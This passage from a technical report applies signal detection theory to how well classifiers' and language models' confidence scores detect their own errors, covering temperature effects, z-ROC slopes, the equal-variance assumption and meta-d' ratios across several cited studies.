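The second input is more uncertain than the first at a temperature of 1 but less uncertain at 0.5, because halving the temperature doubles the gaps between logits. The first input has one rival class, only 0.2 behind, and doubling that small gap lowers the rival's probability only from 0.45 to 0.40. The second has three rival classes, each 1.1 behind, and their combined probability falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The order flips at a temperature of about 0.82. If exactly one of the two predictions is wrong, the flip changes the AUROC and therefore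 the sensitivity.

This problem comes from using the softmax probability as the score. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that dividing every logit by the same constant can't change how inputs rank by highest logit or by logit margin. It can change how they rank by softmax probability, and the paper uses this by choosing the temperature that gives the best AURC on labelled held-out data. Temperature is usually chosen for the best calibration instead.

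In practice temperature scaling seems to have a small effect on ranking, and the direction varies. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that it improved calibration but not ranking on image and language benchmarks. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, however, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found that it usually improved the AUROC, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found a slight loss. On the virus particles the AUROC was 0.797 with and without temperature scaling. Flagging the same share of samples caught 38 of the 52 errors with scaling and 37 without. For most purposes an engineer can treat temperature scaling as a change of criterion, but it's worth recomputing the AUROC afterwards.

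### Sampling temperature in language models

Language models also have a temperature setting, which can change the answer itself as well as the confidence in it. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a softmax over its vocabulary. At a low temperature it draws the most probable token nearly every time, and at a high temperature it draws unlikely tokens more often.

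Cacioli tested whether temperature changes only the criterion, and registered the prediction before collecting the data. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its base version without instruction training, and Mistral-7B-Instruct) answered 8,000 factual questions from two datasets at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If temperature changed only the criterion, the AUROC would stay constant to within 0.016.

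It rose by between 0.071 and 0.146 in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the criterion moved as well. These are the results for the larger dataset, TriviaQA, with the sign of c reversed because the study treats correct answers as the signal:

| Model | AUROC at 0.1 | AUROC at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | 2.85 | 2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | 2.88 | 2.56 |
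| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.857 | 2.51 | 1.43 |

The base model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6% as the temperature rose. Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC to the wider spread of log-probabilities at high temperatures, which pulls the scores of right and wrong answers further apart. Part of the reason is probably that a model at high temperature sometimes samples an answer to which it assigns a low probability. Such answers are usually wrong and have low confidence, so these errors are easy to detect. Adding them can raise the AUROC even if the old errors are as hard to detect as before. Choosing the temperature by AUROC alone would therefore improve error detection but make the model much less accurate.

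Some of the rise may also come from how the study binned its confidence scores. It used 20 bins of equal width, with edges fixed at temperature 1.0. At low temperatures many answers share a bin, and the resulting ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Cacioli reports that the AUROC was robust to the choice of bins, but the bins probably matter more than that check indicated. A later paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), used eight bins of equal count and reported an AUROC of 0.855 for Mistral on TriviaQA at temperature 1.0, before correcting any labels. The first study reported 0.713 for the same model, dataset and temperature.

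The later paper also weakens the result. It added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and corrected the labels, because the automatic scorer had marked many correct answers as wrong. Instead of d', it measured the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that is removed by knowing the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, this share varied by only 0.009 for Mistral, 0.016 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.027 for Gemma, while accuracy fell. For Llama-3-8B-Base it varied by 0.103, about a third of its value of 0.300 at temperature 1.0. Gemma's change is more significant than it looks, because its share at temperature 1.0 was only 0.151.

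The two results are partly compatible, because the first study covers a much wider range of temperatures and uses a different measure. For everyday temperatures, the corrected analysis is the better guide, and it suggests that confidence stays about equally informative for most of these models. This may not hold for other confidence scores. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the AUROC of a method that samples several answers typically rose as the temperature increased from very low values to about 0.7, though the best temperature varied by dataset.

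### Stating the risk in the prompt

Telling a model which mistake would be serious is the closest equivalent of the payoff experiments. Servajean and Servajean did this with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three tasks with two possible answers. In task A the model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, in task B whether it came from speech or writing, and in task C whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The prompt either described one of the two answers as high-risk or didn't mention risk. Each condition had at least 10,000 sentences.

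This is a type 1 task, so the signal is one of the two answers (call it the second), not an error by the model. A higher c means the model is more reluctant to give the second answer. If the models take the warning into account, c should fall when the first answer is risky and rise when the second is.

| Task and model | c, first answer risky | c, no risk stated | c, second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|
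| A, GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| A, DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| A, Mistral | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| B, GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| B, DeepSeek | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| B, Mistral | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| C, GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| C, DeepSeek | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| C, Mistral | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Nearly all the criteria moved in the expected direction. The two exceptions, Mistral in task B when the second answer was risky and DeepSeek in task C when the first answer was risky, were too small to be statistically significant. GPT-5's criterion moved the most by far. Its d' in task A was 3.24 in a separate run that also collected confidence ratings. At that sensitivity, moving c from 0.25 to 0.93 would cut its hit rate from about 91% to 76% and its false alarm rate from about 3% to 0.5%.

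The warnings sometimes changed sensitivity as well. Of 27 comparisons of d' between risk conditions, 19 showed no significant difference, and four showed differences that were statistically significant but too uncertain to count as practically important. The remaining four showed clear differences of 13% to 41%. GPT-5, whose criterion moved furthest, also had the least stable d'. It accounted for three of the four clear differences, including the largest, which was between no stated risk and a risky first answer in task C. The researchers recommend dividing c by d' when sensitivity changes, and the criteria still moved in the same directions when they did so.

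Smaller models may not respond as well. Cacioli gave the two instruction-trained models prompts that encouraged either bold or cautious answers and found no graded shift in the criterion, c. The cautious prompt made Llama refuse 10.6% of the questions and Mistral 8.0%. It moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, so it affected sensitivity more than the criterion, although it should have changed only the criterion.

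Neither experiment shows that a model can adjust an alarm for its own errors on request. An engineer who wants a stricter or looser alarm can change the threshold on the score without risking a change in the answers.

### Changing the model itself

Two studies from October 2026 moved the criterion by steering a model, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it runs. Both studies again concern type 1 decisions.

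Zhou used a model that judges from photographs whether a building is unsafe after an earthquake. On 65 test buildings, it identified only 10 of the 37 unsafe ones but raised no false alarms, which gave a d' of 1.52 and a criterion (c) of 1.35. Zhou then steered the model with a vector derived from pictures of frightening scenes. It now identified 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings but raised false alarms on 10 of the 28 safe ones. The criterion fell by 1.515 and d' fell by 0.493.

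The shift in criterion is convincing, but the loss of sensitivity depends on the correction for a false alarm rate of zero. If the unsteered model had wrongly condemned a single building, its d' would have been 1.03, the same as after steering. Zhou also lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's probabilities until it condemned 38 buildings, as many as the steered model, which reduced its d' from 1.52 to 0.53. Moving a threshold can't change the ROC curve, so this drop shows how much a d' calculated from a single point can vary when the sample is small or the equal-variance model doesn't fit.

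*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models can tell when they should use a tool. On one existing benchmark, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. Their sensitivity was about equal, so the first should call the tool more often and the second less often, which their balanced accuracies alone don't show.

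They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The criterion moved towards acting in all four, with no significant change in sensitivity, although for two of them the data were too noisy to rule out a moderate change. On five other benchmarks, the AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Most of the criterion shift on their own yes-or-no questions reversed when they reworded the questions so that "no" meant acting, so much of it was a growing preference for the word "yes". When they instead trained the same four models on correct answers, sensitivity rose in all of them and the criterion also moved.

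## Do uncertainty scores fit the equal-variance Gaussian model?

Uncertainty scores probably don't fit the model in most cases. The formulas for d' and c assume that, on some scale, the scores of correct predictions and of errors both follow Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation. This assumption is often reasonable for the evidence behind a type 1 decision, but it doesn't carry over to the type 2 task, because a classifier's confidence doesn't fit the model even when its evidence fits perfectly.

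### A perfect observer that breaks the model

Suppose a classifier tells pedestrians from poles using a single number x, which follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 for pedestrians and −1 for poles. Both distributions have standard deviation 1, so the type 1 d' is 2. Pedestrians and poles are equally common. The classifier answers "pedestrian" when x is above 0, which favours neither answer, and it is right Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time. Its confidence is y = |x|, the distance from the boundary. No other confidence score could better separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because the probability that an answer is right, 1/(1 + exp(−2y)), rises with y.

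Poles mirror pedestrians, so it is enough to look at the pedestrians. The part of their bell curve above 0 gives the correct predictions and the part below 0 gives the errors. For distances y ≥ 0, the two densities are

correct: φ(y − 1) / Φ(1)

wrong: φ(y + 1) / Φ(−1)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and the divisors make each area equal to one. These are truncated Gaussians. The correct predictions keep 84% of a bell curve and lose only its left tail. The errors are nothing but a tail, which is highest at the boundary and falls steeply from there. The standard deviations are 0.79 for correct predictions and 0.45 for errors.

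An alarm that flags every prediction closer to the boundary than t has

H = 1 − Φ(−1 − t) / Φ(−1)

F = [Φ(t − 1) − Φ(−1)] / Φ(1)

and putting these rates into d' = z(H) − z(F) gives the type 2 d':

| Flag distances below | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Type 2 d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.9% | 17.8% | 1.12 |
| 1 | 85.7% | 40.6% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 81.1% | 1.50 |

The classifier and its confidence are the same in every row, yet d' rises by a third. A team that loosened its alarm threshold from 0.5 to 2 and computed d' before and after would wrongly conclude that its score had become better at finding errors.

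The truncated shapes are an example of Galvin and colleagues' general result about type 2 distributions, which is why Fleming and Lau advise against type 2 d', a measure that several psychologists had used. They cite simulations by Evans and Azzopardi in which it changed when the observer merely became more or less willing to report high confidence. They consider the area under the curve safer because it needs no Gaussians. (Meta-d', which they like best, builds on the truncated shapes themselves.)

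*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) still uses type 2 d' as its main measure of whether a model can tell which questions it answers correctly. It calculates d' from the model's discrete verdicts on itself. A shift in the model's threshold alone could raise type 2 d', but the paper's conclusion seems to hold up because the AUROC computed from graded confidence also rose for every model.

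### Could a change of scale rescue it?

Truncated or skewed histograms don't refute the model by themselves, because the model needs only one scale on which both distributions are Gaussian. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) defines the binormal model, the general version in which the two Gaussians may have different variances, by postulating that "some unspecified strictly increasing transformation" makes both sets of scores normal. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) adds that Gaussian data produce a binormal ROC curve, but non-Gaussian data can produce one too.

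A non-Gaussian distribution of softmax uncertainties is weak evidence against the model. With two classes, logit margins of 4, 6 and 8 give uncertainties of 0.018, 0.0025 and 0.0003, so a network whose margins are usually large produces a spike near zero and a long tail rather than a bell curve. Converting the uncertainties back into margins spreads out the spike, and the alarm still flags the same inputs if its threshold is converted too.

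Comparing the raw spreads is just as misleading, because their ratio depends on the scale. For the pedestrians and poles, the correct predictions are 1.8 times as spread out as the errors when we measure confidence by distance. When we use the probability of being wrong, 1/(1 + exp(2y)), the standard deviations are almost equal, at 0.133 and 0.136. The ROC curve is the same on both scales.

However, rescaling can't always make the scores fit the model. Some rescaling can always turn one continuous distribution into a Gaussian, but the model requires the same rescaling to turn the other distribution into a Gaussian with the same variance. We can check this with the table above, because rescaling can't change its rates or the values of d' computed from them. Under the equal-variance model, d' would be the same in all three rows. It isn't, so no rescaling can make these two distributions Gaussian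 with equal variances.

Rescaling can't separate tied scores. When a computer rounds many softmax probabilities to exactly one, those predictions stay tied on every scale. Confidence that a language model states in words also produces many ties. Cacioli cites Dai's finding that more than 78% of such answers on a scale from 0 to 100 fall on just three round numbers. Scores like these give only a handful of operating points, and many different pairs of distributions would fit them.

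### The z-ROC, its slope and d_a

If we let the two variances differ, a change of scale can rescue a lot more. Let the scores of correct predictions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the scores of errors have mean μ and standard deviation σ. An alarm that flags scores above t has H = Φ((μ − t)/σ) and F = Φ(−t), so

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) · z(F)

Under this model, the z-ROC, a plot of z(H) against z(F), is a straight line. Its slope is 1/σ, the standard deviation for correct predictions divided by that for errors. The slope is above 1 when scores for correct predictions are more spread out than scores for errors, and below 1 when they are less spread out. Using d' means assuming a slope of exactly 1, as Swets showed by comparing the curves that different measures imply.

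With unequal variances there is no single standard deviation in which to measure the distance between the means. The usual replacement for d' is d_a, which divides by the root mean square of the two:

d_a = μ / √((1 + σ²)/2) = √2 · z(AUROC)

The second equality means that d_a depends only on the area under the curve. When σ is 1, d_a equals d'.

For the pedestrians and poles, the three points in the table lie almost perfectly on a line with a slope of 1.21 (R² = 0.9996). So two Gaussians with different variances describe this alarm well, even though truncated Gaussians generated it. The AUROC is 0.80 and d_a is 1.19.

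Two Gaussians still don't describe the scores exactly. The most uncertain predictions, those right on the boundary, are wrong half the time, so the ROC curve leaves the bottom left corner with a finite slope of 0.84/0.16 = 5.3. An ROC curve from two Gaussians starts out vertical if the variances are equal or the errors' scores vary more, and flat if the correct predictions' scores vary more. No rescaling can therefore make both distributions exactly Gaussian. But the mismatch is small even at a threshold of 0.1, where the alarm flags only 3% of correct predictions. The fitted line gives a hit rate of 17% there, compared with a true rate of 14%.

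This agrees with long experience in medical statistics. Hanley (1988), in *The Robustness of the "Binormal" Assumptions Used in Fitting ROC Curves*, argued that even when the true distributions have another form, such as Poisson or gamma, the binormal curve usually fits so closely that the difference doesn't matter in practice. His argument supports using Gaussians with unequal variances, but it doesn't justify assuming a slope of 1.

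### Slopes measured on language models

In the study that varied sampling temperature, Cacioli also fitted z-ROC lines to language models' confidence. He treated correct answers as the signal and found a slope below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. Treating errors as the signal, as this report does, replaces each slope with its reciprocal, giving values from about 1.2 to 1.9. Slopes above 1 would mean that the scores of correct answers are consistently more spread out than those of errors.

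The later paper, which used fewer bins and corrected many of the labels, doesn't bear this out. These are the slopes at a temperature of 1.0, all converted to errors as the signal:

| Model | First study | Later paper, old labels | Later paper, corrected labels | Corrected, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.75 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
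| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | – | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The first three columns of numbers are for TriviaQA and the last is for Natural Questions. The corrected TriviaQA slopes range from 0.85 to 1.28, or from 0.78 to 1.18 in the paper's convention.

The slope for Llama-3-8B-Base moved from above 1 to below 1. Correcting the labels did not cause this change, because the old and corrected labels both give 0.85. The likely cause is that the first study used equal-width bins, some of which were nearly empty, and its regression weighted a point based on a few answers as heavily as one based on hundreds. The first study also estimated the same ratio by maximum likelihood, which accounts for the number of answers in each bin. Converted to slopes, those estimates were 0.85 for the base model and 1.14 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, very close to the later results.

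Converting the AUROC to d_a provides another check. In the first study, Mistral's AUROC of 0.713 corresponds to a d_a of 0.80, but the fitted d_a was 1.97, a value Cacioli warned was unreliable. In the later paper, the converted and fitted values differ by at most 0.03 for each of the four models, so its slopes are more trustworthy.

The straightness of the later lines, with an R² of at least 0.988, supports the Gaussian model, as Cacioli argues, but only weakly. Hit rates and false alarm rates always rise together, so R² is high for almost any ROC curve, and even the truncated Gaussians reached 0.9996. The results do show that the slope differs between models, because the order of the four is the same on both datasets. The exact slopes may still change, since about 18% of the answers that the corrected scorer marks as wrong are right.

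A literature search found no published z-ROC slope for the errors of an image classifier. Researchers who study confidence in neural networks tend to report the AUROC, which *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) calls the standard metric, but the AUROC doesn't measure the slope. For the virus-particle classifier in the previous section, a line through the four published operating points gives a rough slope of about 1.3. But only 13 errors separate the strictest threshold from the loosest, so the true slope could easily be 1.

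### What could tilt the line?

The z-ROC slope depends on the order of the uncertainty scores, not their scale. Saturated softmax outputs squeeze most correct predictions into a narrow range near zero uncertainty, but this can affect the slope only where rounding creates ties. A better explanation has to account for why the order of the predictions differs from what equal variances would give.

The type 2 task itself is one reason. Truncation alone gave a slope of 1.21 in the example with pedestrians and poles, where every object was equally hard. Real test sets mix easy and hard inputs, which makes the line steeper. If half the objects have a type 1 d' of 1 and the other half a d' of 4, the slope over the same three thresholds rises to about 1.4. Nearly all the errors come from the hard objects and lie close to the boundary, while the correct predictions come from both kinds and spread over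 a wide range.

Cacioli offers a similar explanation for language models. A model has learned some facts very well and others only barely, so its confidence varies a lot across correct answers. Its wrong answers are best guesses, and their confidence clusters in the middle. Psychologists explain unequal variances in human memory experiments in much the same way. This explanation fits the two models with slopes above 1, but it must be incomplete, because Llama-3-8B-Base has a slope below 1.

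Confident errors lower the slope because they stretch the distribution of errors towards low uncertainty. Cacioli found signs of such errors by having the models score answers they hadn't given. In most conditions, the correct answer, in the dataset's wording, got a lower average log-probability than the model's own wrong answer. The same correct answers were clearly distinguishable from wrong answers picked at random, with a d_a between 1.7 and 3.4. The log-probabilities therefore carried some information about which answer was true, but the fluency of the models' own mistakes masked it.

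A very different explanation places the unequal variance in the way an observer computes confidence. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, simulate an observer who chooses between two options but computes confidence with a softmax over k options. The evidence for each option is Gaussian with the same variance. With k = 2, evidence for the chosen option raises confidence exactly as much as evidence for the other option lowers it. With more options, the chosen one matters more, by a factor of

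1 + Σ exp(μ(x_j − x_i))

where x_i is the evidence for the unchosen option in question, μ is the observer's sensitivity, and the sum runs over all the remaining unchosen options. If k is 10 and all nine unchosen options have equal evidence, the factor is 9. Confidence then varies more with the evidence for the true option than with the evidence for the other one, although the evidence itself has the same variance in every direction.

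Kozyra and colleagues also trained small image networks to recognize between two and ten different handwritten digits. They compared bright, very noisy images with dimmer, less noisy ones, adjusted so that the networks got 55% right on both. The networks were more confident on the bright images, and the gap grew with the number of digits. The mechanism is plausible for classifiers, which run a softmax over many classes. But the study's variances are for directions of evidence, not for correct and wrong predictions, so it doesn't predict which way a z-ROC for errors should tilt. Shekhar (2024) supports the older view that the evidence itself can vary unequally. In image networks ranging from four layers to standard large ones, increasing the stimulus energy raised both the signal and its variance.

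A measured slope can't show which of these explanations is right. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, simulated an observer with unequal variances and found that an equal-variance model could fit the data well if it let confidence be more accurate for one answer than for the other. An unequal-variance model could likewise fit data from an equal-variance observer whose confidence differed in this way. They studied type 1 curves built from confidence ratings, but a similar ambiguity is likely for classifiers. If a car's confidence reveals errors among "pedestrian" labels better than among "pole" labels, pooling the two could produce a slope other than 1 even if each label alone had a slope of 1. Drawing a separate curve for each predicted class is an easy way to check for this.

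### What the wrong model costs

Suppose the scores of correct predictions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of errors have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5. The z-ROC slope is then 1/1.5 = 0.67. At a threshold of 1, the alarm catches 74.8% of errors and flags 15.9% of correct predictions, so the equal-variance formula gives d' = 0.67 + 1 = 1.67.

The car's safety case requires the alarm to catch 99% of errors. The engineer assumes that the uncertainty scores for errors follow a Gaussian with mean 1.67 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold is set 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at −0.66. The alarm catches only 96.2% of errors because the true distribution has a longer lower tail than the engineer assumed.

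| Threshold | Hit rate the engineer expects | True hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 15.9% |
| −0.66 | 99% | 96.2% | 74.5% |
| −1.49 | 99.9% | 99% | 93.2% |

Among 10,000 predictions with 500 errors, the alarm misses 19 errors, nearly four times the 5 that the engineer promised. Catching 99% of errors would take a threshold of −1.49, at which the alarm flags 93% of correct predictions. The alarm would then be of little use, because the car would accept only about 650 of the 10,000 predictions, compared with about 2,440 at −0.66.

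The stricter threshold barely makes the accepted predictions more reliable. The residual error is 0.78% at −0.66 and 0.77% at −1.49, and it would rise if the threshold went lower. Scores for errors are more spread out than scores for correct predictions, so they become relatively more common in the far tail. Below a score of −1.6, a prediction therefore becomes more likely to be wrong as the classifier becomes more certain. Two Gaussians with different variances always produce such a reversal at one end. It is a real danger if the classifier makes very confident errors, but the fitted curve will contain it even if the classifier doesn't make them, so it is worth examining the most confident errors directly.

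When the slope is above 1, the equal-variance model overestimates how many correct predictions must be flagged to catch nearly all errors. For the pedestrians and poles, using a d' measured at a threshold of 1, the model predicts that catching 99% of errors requires flagging 85% of correct predictions, but the true figure is 80%. Without knowing the slope, an engineer can't tell whether the model overestimates or underestimates this figure.

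The slope can also change which classifier has the better alarm. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Base has a higher AUROC than Mistral (0.85 against 0.79). But with the corrected slopes and values of d_a, an alarm that catches 99% of errors would also flag 87% of Llama's correct answers and 79% of Mistral's. The exact percentages are uncertain because they are calculated at or slightly beyond the edge of the measured points. Still, Mistral would probably be the better choice when the alarm must miss almost no errors.

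### Alternatives to equal variances

The smallest change is to fit the unequal-variance model and report its slope alongside d_a. The fit needs at least two operating points, preferably many more, with enough errors falling between them. In the worked example, d_a is 1.57 at every threshold, whereas d' is 1.67 at a threshold of 1 and 1.11 at a threshold of −0.66.

d_a has a weakness of its own. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, compare it with the best that any observer could do with the same two distributions, and find that it can fall short by almost 30% when the means are far apart and the variances very different. If the means are equal, d_a is zero even though the more variable distribution dominates both tails, so extreme scores in either direction still carry information.

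An alarm can use that information by flagging predictions according to the likelihood ratio, the density of errors at a given score divided by the density of correct predictions there. In the worked example, it would flag scores above one threshold and also scores far below −1.6, where the classifier is unusually confident. The resulting ROC curve has no reversal and is never below the original. But the gain can be small. At a 99% hit rate, this alarm would flag 92.6% of correct predictions instead of 93.2%. The gain also depends on the densities in the far tails, which are hard to estimate because there are hardly any data there.

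Another option is to choose a family of curves without the reversal. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that a binormal curve keeps flattening from left to right only if the variances are equal, and proposes curves based on the beta distribution instead. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) estimates the unknown rescaling from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the scale on which the model holds. It concentrates on a version in which the two distributions differ only by a shift on that scale, which avoids the reversal but ignores any difference in spread.

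An engineer can often set a threshold without a model, by sorting the scores of known errors and taking the value that 99% of them exceed. Given enough errors, this would give a threshold near −1.49 in the worked example. With only 51 errors, as for the virus particles, 1% is about half an error, so the engineer has to choose between a threshold that depends on one or two cases and a fitted line whose slope is also uncertain. Plotting the fitted curve over the observed one at least shows whether they agree at the high hit rates that a safety alarm needs.

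## Can error detection be compared between classifiers of different accuracy?

The AUROC alone isn't enough to compare error detection between classifiers of different accuracy, because accuracy affects it in two opposing ways. Lower accuracy adds errors that may be easy to catch, which would raise the AUROC, but it also tends to leave the classifier with worse information about which of its answers are right, which lowers it. A difference in AUROC between two such classifiers is therefore hard to interpret.

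### How accuracy changes the AUROC

In the earlier list of ten predictions, six are correct, at confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and four are wrong, at 0.96, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55. The AUROC is 0.75. If an engineer retrains the network and it gives the same ten confidences but now also gets the object at 0.70 wrong, accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. Of the 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction, 21 now have lower confidence for the wrong one, so the AUROC rises to 0.84.

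An alarm that goes off below 0.75 used to catch two of four errors, with one false alarm. Now it catches three of five, with no false alarms. But it flags the same three objects, and the seven it accepts still include the same two errors. The alarm looks better only because the classifier now misclassifies a flagged object that it used to classify correctly.

Jaeger and colleagues make this point with a classifier of apes and bears, and conclude that any method that alters the classifier creates its own test set. Even a standard method like averaging a network's softmax over many dropout passes changes some of its labels, so the averaged version has different errors to detect from the plain one. The area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, can mislead even more. Jaeger and colleagues note that it is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier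 still makes many errors.

The opposite effect shows up in the earlier classifier of pedestrians and poles. Its distance from the boundary is the best possible confidence score, yet the AUROC depends on how far apart the two classes are:

| Type 1 d' | Accuracy | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Fleming and Lau explain this with the extreme case of an observer who is only guessing. Such an observer's correct answers are luck, so nothing could distinguish them from the errors. As d' grows, more of the correct predictions lie far from the boundary while the errors stay close to it. An AUROC of 0.80 is therefore the best possible for a classifier with a d' of 2, but a classifier with a d' of 3 could do better. The AUROC also depends on the type 1 criterion, which sets how readily the classifier answers "pedestrian".

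Type 2 d' has the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports it for models whose accuracy on trivia questions ranges from 36% to 93%. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 1.02, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it answered only 51% of the questions correctly, while GPT 5.2 answered 85% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93%. Many of the small model's errors may be on questions it knows nothing about, while the large models' few errors may be near misses, which are harder to detect. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the small model is better at recognizing what it knows.

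The paper's comparisons before and after fine-tuning are more convincing, at least for its smallest Qwen model. Type 2 d' rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%, so higher accuracy can't explain the gain. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 36% to 51%, which could explain part of the improvement in type 2 d'.

### Meta-d' and its ratio to d'

Psychologists have the same problem when they compare people who differ in accuracy on a task. Their standard solution is meta-d', the type 1 d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. It is in the same units as d', so you can divide it by d'.

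The first step is to calculate the type 1 d' and the criterion c from the labels alone, using the share of pedestrians and the share of poles that the classifier labelled "pedestrian".

It then sets the measured d' aside and considers an ideal observer with some other sensitivity m. The observer's evidence has mean m/2 for pedestrians and −m/2 for poles. The observer answers "pedestrian" when the evidence is above the criterion, and gives confidence rating k when it falls between two boundaries, t_k and t_(k+1). For an object whose evidence has mean μ, the probability of rating k, given that the answer was "pedestrian", is

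P(k) = [Φ(t_(k+1) − μ) − Φ(t_k − μ)] / [1 − Φ(c − μ)]

The formula for "pole" answers is its mirror image. A program searches for the values of m and the boundaries that make the observed ratings most likely, while keeping the criterion divided by m equal to the observed c/d'. The fitted m is meta-d'. A five-point confidence scale has four boundaries for each answer, so the program fits nine numbers, m and the eight boundaries.

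If the confidence score is fine-grained and the criterion is neutral, you can read meta-d' from the table above. Suppose a classifier has a d' of 2 and an AUROC of 0.66. An ideal observer with that AUROC has a d' of 1, so the classifier's meta-d' is 1 and the ratio of meta-d' to d' is 0.5. A second classifier with a d' of 1 and the same AUROC has a ratio of 1. A better confidence score could greatly improve error detection for the first classifier. For the second, only a better classifier, or evidence that the classifier doesn't use, would help.

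Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, simulated an observer with a d' of 2 and added noise to the evidence behind the confidence ratings but not the decisions. The measured d' stayed at 2.0, and the ratio fell to about 0.64. In real data, a low ratio isn't enough to show that the evidence was noisier, because boundaries that shift between trials have the same effect. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the observer gets more information after deciding. A car's ratio could exceed 1 in a similar way if its confidence score used a sensor that the classifier ignored.

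Dividing meta-d' by d' corrects for accuracy well but not perfectly. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) found that this ratio still depends on type 1 performance, though much less than the difference between meta-d' and d' does. The ratio also varied considerably when the same people were retested with the usual number of trials. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found that task difficulty still had small effects on the ratio. The ratio can also take extreme values when d' is close to zero.

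### Three language models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on the same three tasks they used to study stated risks: sentiment (A), speech or writing (B) and deleted words (C). The models gave each judgement and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in task A and 10,000 each in tasks B and C.

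| Task and model | d' | meta-d' | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| A, DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| A, Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| B, GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| B, DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| B, Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| C, GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| C, DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
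| C, Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

The ratios range from about 0.65 to 0.90, all clearly below 1, so the confidence ratings lose some of the information behind the answers. GPT-5's ratio hardly changes between tasks, but its AUROC varies from 0.73 to 0.87. Across the nine rows, the AUROC has a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'. GPT-5's AUROC is higher for sentiment than for speech and writing most likely because it is better at judging sentiment, but someone who looked only at the AUROC might conclude that it is much better at judging its own answers about sentiment.

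The two measures can disagree about which result is better. DeepSeek in task A has a higher AUROC than Mistral in task B (0.805 against 0.668), but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this pair, which differs in both model and task, to illustrate the problem. When they compared models within one task, the AUROC and the ratio mostly agreed. In task C, though, the size of the AUROC gap is misleading. GPT-5's AUROC is about 0.2 higher than the other two models', largely because its d' is more than twice theirs. Its ratio is also higher, but the researchers consider that difference inconclusive in practical terms.

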